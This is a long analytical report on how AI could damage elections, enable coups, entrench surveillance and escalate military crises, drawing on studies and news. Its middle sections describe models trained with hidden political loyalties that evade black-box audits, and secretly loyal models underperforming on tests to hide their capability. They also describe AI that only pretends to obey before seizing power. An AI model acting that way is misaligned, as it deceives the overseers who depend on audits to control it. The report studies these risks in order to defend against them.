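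The court found that the campaign had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage through undeclared funding and hidden uses of digital technology and AI that broke electoral law. The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Romania's intelligence services suspected a foreign state and pointed to Russian methods, but the documents did not prove who directed the campaign. Journalists at the Romanian outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

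AI's role in the Romanian campaign is mostly unproven. The ruling mentions AI but doesn't identify a single AI-made video or AI-run account, and nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. Paid influencers and coordinated accounts existed long before language models. The campaign did exploit TikTok's system for choosing which videos people see, which is a form of AI, but that is very different from using AI to run large numbers of fake people. Romania is therefore good evidence that hidden online campaigning can cause an election crisis, but it offers little evidence about what generative AI can do.

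In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, because the public cannot check it. The electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in March. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round in May, but the centrist mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, won the runoff with 54%. The court rejected Simion's request to annul that result too. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, which he denies.

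### The US midterms and Ireland's presidential election

American campaigns used AI openly before the midterm elections of November 2026. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a fabricated video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The words came from a real interview with the online outlet Punchbowl News, but Schumer had never said them on camera. The video carried a small label marking it as AI-generated. No federal law specifically bans deceptive AI in political advertising, but many states have their own laws.

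Campaigns also began to use AI for text conversations with voters, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in the study with debaters. Their sources include a July 2026 report by the broadcaster NPR and a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The company sells this service, so it has an incentive to say that it works.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate yet of how many midterm votes AI changed, and making one would be difficult. A campaign would have to leave a random group of voters alone, compare them with the voters its AI contacted, and wait for official records of who voted, which do not show whom people voted for. So the midterms currently offer evidence that campaigns use AI, but not that AI decided any race.

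Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn. It imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and spread on Facebook until Meta removed it. Connolly denounced it, the press reported the hoax, and she won with 63% of the vote. She had a large lead in the polls, so the fake could have lost her some votes without changing the result, though it might have changed the result of a close race.

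### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the main sceptical case in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that there was already far more false content than anyone could read, so producing more of it changes little. In their view, demand limits misinformation, because most people see little of it and those who seek it out tend to hold strong views already. Better quality also matters less than one might expect, because a crude fake satisfies people who want to believe it.

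Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supported those who doubted the threat from AI misinformation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Many of the deceptive ones would have been easy to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified, although Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure covers only what the fact-checkers noticed.

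The argument about demand is weaker for chatbots than for fake news, because people already go to chatbots with questions. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters with different views. In 56% of cases, the chatbots recommended either Geert Wilders's far-right party or the main left-wing alliance. This pattern could affect people who took the advice even if nobody intended it. Altay himself told *New Scientist* that the effects in the 2025 chatbot studies were much bigger than those of ordinary campaigns, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

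The sceptics are right about the elections so far, and their case against panic over fabricated videos has held up well. But it applies much less to a future in which most voters get their political information from a few companies' chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls the models could decide which positions voters can use them to hear argued. If that happened, giving all sides the same access to AI would not be enough to make a contest equal.

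### Using AI to correct beliefs and find agreement

The abilities that make chatbots persuasive can also make people better informed. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that this works even when people think they are talking to a human, which suggests that the arguments matter more than trust in AI. But later work has shown that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is also less able to correct a misconception when people think the chatbot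 is politically biased.

AI may also help groups to agree. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Members of a small group write their opinions on an issue such as immigration, and the system drafts a statement that they might all support. They criticise the draft, and the system produces another. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, the system does not check whether opinions are based on facts, and none of the groups had to face the consequences of a decision. A parliament could use such a tool to find out what citizens might accept, but somebody would have to choose the questions.

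### From damaged elections to catastrophe

A stolen or discredited election does not kill millions of people unless it leads to something else that does. The dispute over Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 presidential election led to fighting that killed about 3,000 people, roughly a thousandth of the deaths needed to meet Chin's definition of a catastrophe.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that if AI swarms spread enough doubt about electoral commissions and courts, people might accept "emergency" measures such as postponing elections or rejecting certified results. A leader could then use the emergency to dismantle the remaining checks on power. The leader would also need officials, judges and soldiers to go along with it, and a dictatorship in one country would still fall short of a lasting catastrophe. In Romania, a court cancelled an election on evidence that the public could not fully check, which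 is close to the step that Schroeder and colleagues fear. But the country voted again within six months, and the winner took office.

Distrust could also weaken the response to a separate disaster. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and found fewer infections where people had more trust in the government and one another. Trust may not have caused the difference, since trusting countries also tend to be well run. Even so, a government that half the country considers illegitimate would probably struggle to persuade people to stay at home or accept a vaccine. For AI to have this effect, it would have to lower trust greatly and for a long time. The main chatbot experiments measured opinions about issues and candidates rather than trust, and in the study with debaters the effects had mostly faded after about ten months.

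It is therefore most important to protect the losing side's ability to check the result. Paper ballots, public counts and recounts give people who distrust everything they see online something else to rely on. Courts can help by publishing the evidence when they overturn a vote.

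## Seizing and keeping power with fewer people

A leader who wants to hold on to power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to pass on and carry out orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, but the soldiers did not do so. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said lawmakers had been able to vote partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

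In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes power, using AI in place of human supporters. No one is known to have attempted one, so the argument that it could happen starts from how ordinary coups succeed or fail.

### Why coups depend on expectations

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Choosing the losing side is extremely dangerous, but officers can rarely tell which side that is while a coup is under way, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. An officer may therefore defend a government he dislikes if he expects the coup to fail, or stand aside when a government he likes is attacked if he expects the coup to succeed.

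Plotters try to make success look inevitable. According to a review in Australian Outlook, they bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". High-ranking plotters succeed more often. A general can address the whole army through its normal channels, while a sergeant may have to capture a radio station first. In Spain in February 1981, rebels held the lower house of parliament hostage and one regional commander put tanks on the streets of Valencia, while several other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos then appeared on television in uniform to condemn the coup, and it collapsed the next day.

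A plot to seize power could be more likely to succeed if it needs fewer people. Suppose it works only if every commander complies, and each does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With 20 commanders, the chance that all comply is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI lets the plotters manage with 3, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%.

The assumption that commanders decide independently is weak, because they watch one another. Suppose instead that the coup looks likely to succeed 80% of the time, and that each commander complies with probability 0.98 when it looks likely to succeed and 0.08 when it doesn't. The average commander still complies 80% of the time, but the results are very different because commanders now tend to comply or refuse together.

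| How commanders decide | All 20 comply | All 3 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 51% |
| By what they expect to happen | 53% | 75% |

In the second case, reducing the number of commanders helps the plotters much less. If they could make the coup look successful every time, the chance with 20 commanders would rise from 53% to 67%. AI that shapes what officers believe could therefore help plotters almost as much as AI that replaces officers.

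Replacing people with AI also makes decisions less independent of one another. Twenty units running copies of the same model will tend to respond to an illegal order in the same way. If the model reliably refuses, the whole force refuses, but a single flaw could make every unit obey.

### Three ways to do without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. For all three, the paper assumes AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, including systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

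In the first, AI systems are openly loyal to whoever holds an office. This could happen without a plot. For example, a country might buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Because the head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, the arrangement would look normal until he gave an illegal order.

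AI could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the people it works for. Forethought worries most about executives at AI companies. Once AI does most of a company's research, a chief executive could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might run military equipment.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs could leave fewer companies able to build it, and a government might merge those that remain for security reasons. Access could also narrow within a company. Developers already sensibly withhold dangerous hacking abilities from most users, but a chief executive or president may be able to demand an exemption. If AI also replaces the company's researchers, fewer employees will know what its best models can do.

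These conditions make one another worse. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could hide a model's secret loyalty from outside auditors, who would have weaker tools. A secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform in tests, so that nobody outside the group knew how capable it was.

### Through the army, a company or elected office

Plotters of a military coup might command loyal robots directly, rely on hidden loyalties built into military AI systems, or hack machines that serve someone else. The army would not have to be fully automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

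Forethought also describes a coup in which human soldiers do the fighting but nearly all officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters tamper with the adviser so that it tells them all at the same time that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would need far less automation than a robot army and would be a very efficient way of "making a fact". But officers could still phone one another to check, and a king or president could still go on television to deny it.

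Seizing power through a company takes more steps. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the United States puts all advanced AI development under Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every new system. The armed forces install those systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. This works only if human oversight of development disappears, every audit misses the hidden loyalty, and the armed forces depend on one supplier.

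In another scenario, a company's robots secretly build an army of small drones. This is harder to believe, because factories need land, electricity and materials, which other people can see. AI companies are also much weaker than governments today, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

An elected leader starts with far more power than a company executive. He could use AI to plan campaigns, watch opponents and find legal grounds to prosecute them, then invoke emergency powers and dissolve the legislature. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. AI could also replace officials who might refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused,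 and the third in line carried out the order. The refusals alerted the public, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An obedient AI system would have carried out the order without giving the public that warning.

### Democracy is declining without AI's help

Elected leaders have been weakening the checks on their power for years. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that 41% of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9% in 2005. A summary by the World Expression Forum (WEXFO, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and says 74% of people now live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. In the United States, V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, while its measures of elections stayed stable.

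This trend began long before language models, and the figures do not show that AI contributed to it. They also depend heavily on a few large countries, since reclassifying India alone would move more than a sixth of the world's people into a different category. Staffan Lindberg, who leads the V-Dem team, finds that the current decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent, according to Re: Russia. Singh has argued in the Journal of Democracy that coups are not making a comeback, although the norms against them are starting to erode. These trends matter because AI that can replace officials and soldiers would arrive when many leaders are already trying to escape checks on their power.

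### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have built small models with secret loyalties to see whether auditors would notice. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of an openly available model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage harmful acts that favoured one politician, but only in certain conversations. In other conversations, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

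The auditors could talk to the models and manipulate the conversation, but they could not examine the models' internal workings. When they did not know which politician was involved, none of their five standard techniques revealed the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the politician, direct questioning worked best, but it succeeded in only 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

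Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of the data for anything suspicious. When an eighth of the data had been tampered with, five of the seven items that got the highest rating were tampered items. When about 3% had been tampered with, one of the three items with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. These counts are very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a skilled attacker might use training data that looks harmless.

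An earlier experiment also suggests that access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams search for a hidden aim in a model. Three teams could inspect the model and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

None of these models could plan a coup or pass a loyalty on to its successors. Lamerton and Roger's models were also unreliable outside the original test conversations, and creating them took a lot of specially prepared data. Someone creating such a model at a major AI company today would probably leave traces that colleagues could find. But the experiments show that a model can pass an outside interview while hiding a loyalty, so armed forces should not accept an interview as proof that a model is safe.

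### How far armies have automated

The military scenarios require machines that can seize and hold buildings with few people to operate or repair them. Armies are far from having such machines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, but people controlled them remotely. Some newer drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. People still choose most targets, load the weapons and make repairs, so a coup leader would need their cooperation.

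The trend is less reassuring. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began partly because the department would not accept a contract that ruled out such weapons. Competition with other armies also pushes governments to automate faster than they can test. The risk of a coup depends less on the number of drones than on how many people a commander needs to use them and whether those people can stop him.

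### Surveillance and unrest in China

Keeping power also takes people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 full-time staff, one for roughly every 180 citizens, and ran a large network of informers. It still could not save the regime. When about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities had thousands of armed police and troops ready but did not order them to shoot. AI could take over much of the surveillance, and in theory it could eventually shoot protesters too.

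The best evidence on surveillance comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined news data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of local government purchases. About one in four episodes was a protest, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. Local police and security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest.

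Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition deters unrest, because places with more unrest buy more AI, which would make a direct comparison between places with more and less of it misleading. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people protest. If facial recognition deters unrest, weather that favours unrest should cause less of it in places that already have a lot of the technology.

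A one-standard-deviation increase in facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, but cameras alone had no clear effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects some places being richer or better run. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence that AI can let a government control people with fewer staff.

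The result is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the main test it is significant only at the 10% level. The weather is random, but the amount of AI a place has bought is not, so other differences between places could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues find that the technology and the regime help each other, though they do not claim that China's political stability is mainly due to AI. Companies that won security contracts after unrest released about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary customers.

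*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These purchases coincide with a decline in the quality of their institutions. The technology may damage institutions, or governments already heading towards repression may buy more of it.

Language models could extend surveillance from faces to everything people write. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

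People can still protest under heavy surveillance. In November 2022, crowds demonstrated against COVID lockdowns in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities, in places full of cameras. Police tracked down some of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. Identifying protesters works best when there are few enough for police to arrest or frighten each one. A very large crowd still forces a government to choose between giving way and using violence, and for now governments need people to carry out that violence.

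### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Dictatorships often end when the ruler dies, loses a war, is betrayed by insiders or faces crowds too large to suppress. Forethought argues that AI could remove some of these threats to his rule. A ruler with AI soldiers and officials could replace even his closest allies, leaving no insiders to betray him. AI systems could also keep pursuing his goals after his death.

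*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest version of this argument. Human institutions change partly because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. An AI system could store a detailed record of a ruler's goals, compare its copies to correct errors and consult the original when questions arose. If such systems also controlled overwhelming military force, nobody inside the regime could overthrow them. The paper concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years or more.

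That argument shows at most that permanence is technically possible. A regime with a perfect record of its ruler's goals could still make bad decisions in wars, famines or other unforeseen crises. To cause a lasting global catastrophe, the dictatorship would also have to reach far beyond one country. Forethought suggests that very fast AI progress might give one country such a large lead that whoever seized power there could dominate the rest of the world. The coup would have to succeed, the country would have to gain and keep that lead, and the AI would have to remain loyal. There is no direct evidence for the last two steps, but they deserve attention because the loss would be so large and nobody could correct it afterwards.

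### Reasons a plot might fail

Power may stay dispersed, because several companies make advanced models and the models that anyone can download are only months behind. If that continues, a company that tried to seize power would face opponents with similar tools. Forethought replies that the gap could widen quickly once AI speeds up AI research. A more immediate problem is that competition between companies offers much less protection against an elected leader, who can buy from all of them.

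AI may also refuse unlawful orders, which could make it a better safeguard than soldiers, who often obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the army went in without him. But an AI system would first have to recognise that an order was illegal. South Korea's president can declare martial law but cannot stop parliament from meeting. AI soldiers under Yoon's orders would have had to know this, work out what was happening and decide within minutes, perhaps while a skilled lawyer or another AI told them that the order was legal. Whoever controls an AI system's training could also train it beforehand not to refuse.

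Would-be dictators might not trust their own AI. A plotter who replaces his generals with AI is risking his life on software he may not understand, and systems that only appear to obey him could use the coup to take power themselves. That should deter a careful plotter, but it may not deter one who is overconfident or expects to go to prison if he leaves office. Better methods of checking a model's goals would help plotters as well as their opponents, because a plotter could use them to confirm that his AI was loyal.

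### Safeguards and who controls them

Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties. It also recommends letting auditors see the training data, the code and the inside of the model, which is consistent with the experiments on hidden loyalties. Companies could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether someone had changed the model. These protections must work against a company's own chief executive, but the board committees that oversee audits under the White House accord may not be independent enough when the chief executive is the suspect.

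Armies can also divide control by having different officers command separate groups of autonomous weapons, or by requiring several people to approve any large operation. Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that one hidden loyalty or software flaw affects the whole force, unless they all build their products with the same company's AI. An off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement would give people a last chance to intervene.

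Shared access is harder, because wider access to dangerous abilities also helps terrorists and criminals. Forethought proposes different access for different abilities. Most people would get AI that is good at strategy, so that no politician had a better adviser than everyone else. Hacking abilities would go first to the people who defend important systems. Weapons research would stay closed to the public, but more than one branch of government would oversee it.

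A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they can still help if removing them takes time and alerts other people, or if they prevent a tempting opportunity. Forethought points out that some people seize power only when they happen to be in a position to do so.

Some safeguards would give power to a different small group. If AI systems must follow the law, someone has to decide what the law means in disputed cases. Training them to obey a committee's rulings could allow the committee to stage a coup. Courts already interpret the law, but if a supreme court declared itself the government, soldiers and officials would probably ignore it, while AI trained to defer to the court completely would obey. Forethought considers having AI predict what the committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this standard is less clear. It also suggests,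 more tentatively, that governments could forbid the use of autonomous weapons against their own citizens. A leader who wanted to clear a parliament by force would then still need human soldiers to do it.

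## AI advice and escalation in military crises

A decision-support system is software that gives officials or commanders information, forecasts or recommended actions. AI in these systems can shape much of what an army decides, even if people formally make every decision. If such a system gave bad advice during a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, it could help start a war that killed millions. There is good evidence that armed forces use these systems and that language models often escalate in simulated crises, but very little evidence about how leaders would treat such advice in a real crisis.

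### From a warning to an order

Suppose a state notices that a rival is moving missiles out of their bases. Its response goes through five steps, and AI can take part in each:

1. Sensing: software searches satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages for anything unusual.
2. Interpretation: analysts decide whether the movement is an exercise, a precaution or preparation for an attack, perhaps after reading a language model's summary.
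3. Options: staff draw up possible responses, using software that matches weapons to targets or predicts the rival's reaction.
4. Choice: a commander or head of government picks one.
5. Execution: units carry out the order, and software may plan their routes or guide their weapons.

An early mistake can affect every later step. If a summary wrongly describes a military exercise as preparation for an attack, staff will plan responses to an attack, and the leader who chooses among them may never see the images the summary was based on.

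Shared software can also make a mistake look like a well-supported conclusion. Suppose that the rival is preparing to attack in 1 out of 1,000 such cases, and that an agency's analysis detects 99% of real preparations but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. If one agency reports an attack, the chance that it is real is about 9%. If three agencies report one after independent analyses, the chance is about 99.9%. But if all three ran the same model on the same data, their agreement adds no evidence, so the chance is still about 9%. A leader who assumed the analyses were independent would feel almost certain of an attack that probably was not coming.

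AI's effect on how long leaders have to think is less clear. If a leader has 30 minutes to respond and AI cuts the analysis from 20 minutes to 5, the leader has 25 minutes to think instead of 10. But if the rival speeds up too and the leader must respond within 15 minutes, the time to think falls back to 10 minutes.

### Systems in use in 2026

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. It puts satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen, marks possible targets and helps staff choose weapons. The head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said in 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 users, and NATO bought its own version that year. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that, with Maven, about 20 people in one US Army corps could do the kind of targeting work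 that had taken some 2,000 in the Iraq war. A smaller staff also means fewer people to notice a mistake.

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using several AI tools in the bombing of Iran. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the same campaign.

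Human approval can be a weak check when officers review each target for only seconds. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently.

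There is less public information about China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations, but says there are still few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

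Most of these accounts are about finding and striking targets in conventional wars. There is no public evidence that a head of government has relied on a language model to decide whether to escalate a nuclear crisis.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

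Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options based on the strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which ranks the steps from a minor dispute to all-out nuclear war. Eight options were concessions, one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions, eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

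Payne reports how high each model climbed in its 14 games:

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accounts of the study differ on whether the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games or only made nuclear signals, such as moving weapons forward. The paper reports in one passage that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and in another that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. But the second figure counts every action from a tactical strike upwards, including two options that only threaten a larger attack, so it could include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne says states made such threats without an earlier nuclear strike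 only three times, so at most three of the 20 games counted could be of this kind. That leaves actual nuclear strikes in at least 17 of the 21 games played, or 81%.

All-out nuclear war happened in three of the games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental. In both cases the program replaced a choice by GPT-5.2, which had chosen a last warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

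GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In its six games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level only once, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached the tactical level every time and won six out of eight. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

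Payne writes in his abstract that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. The models never used any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing badly. But they chose to return all forces to their original positions 45 times, about 7% of all choices, and many people would call that a withdrawal. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

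### A test with far less nuclear use

A benchmark published in August 2026 had more reassuring results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 151 situations, 76 of them crises in which it might escalate. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended either threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them.

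Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest is probably because each side reacted to the other's escalation and could win by escalating further.

The answers also changed when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would get a confident recommendation, with no sign that the next answer might be the opposite. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States, though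 this gap could reflect real differences in policy rather than bias.

Earlier studies also found that language models escalated conflicts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five older models each run eight fictional countries, and all five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

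Unlike the other studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with people. In the study, 214 national-security experts and, separately, language models played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on much of the overall approach, but the models' choices could be more aggressive and changed considerably with the details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether experts would have avoided nuclear weapons where Payne's models used them.

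### What the games can and cannot show

Payne calls the models' refusal to concede puzzling, but the design of his game offers a simple explanation. A player who conceded lost ground, and the score did not include deaths. Several of the instructions warned that backing down would look weak or invite more challenges. Giving up a disputed province to avoid a nuclear war would save millions of people in a real crisis, but in this game it only moved a player closer to losing. The models also had no information about their opponents beyond a short profile and the record of play, and they could not consult allies or open secret talks.

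The choice of models also limits the study. Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 4 before the study appeared, and Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller, faster model than Google's best. Newer models may be more or less cautious. A military version would also have its own instructions, secret data and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately.

The tournament's 21 games are too few to estimate how likely AI is to cause a war, but they can reveal behaviour that a buyer should test for. Crises often have deadlines, and GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to anyone who tested it only without one.

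The main thing these games lack is a human commander. A useful experiment would compare how officers handle the same simulated crisis with no adviser, with an AI adviser, and with an AI adviser that sometimes makes serious mistakes. Without such experiments, studies of what models recommend are weak evidence of how leaders would act.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgement and could change it after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, and those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the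 most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make some officers worse at judging its advice. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft, with nothing at stake.

Weapons crews have acted on errors by automated systems in combat. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the jet as an enemy missile. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

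Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet satellite warning of 26 September 1983 as a false alarm, although the system rated it as highly reliable. The system had reported one American missile and then four more, and Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov could not launch missiles himself and his superiors might have had the same doubts, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war.

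Petrov could doubt the warning because he could see that it showed only a few missiles and that radar had detected none. Software that combined the satellite and radar data into a single estimate, such as a 90% chance of attack, might have hidden both facts. A better design would show officers the evidence for and against an attack side by side, and ask for their own judgement before displaying the software's estimate.

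### Could AI advice encourage restraint?

People also misread crises without AI. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but under stress the crew came to believe it was descending towards them. A system that drew attention to the contradiction might have saved the airliner.

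An AI adviser could give a head of government innocent explanations for a rival's behaviour, describe how the government's own moves look to that rival, or point out that every option being considered involves force. It would have no career to risk by disagreeing with the leader, but language models' tendency to agree with their users could cancel that advantage.

Payne's games provide some support for this. In one, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral in similar terms but then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes because backing down would look weak. A model can therefore describe a misperception accurately and still recommend escalation, which makes it more promising for critiquing other people's plans than for producing plans.

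### Human control of nuclear weapons

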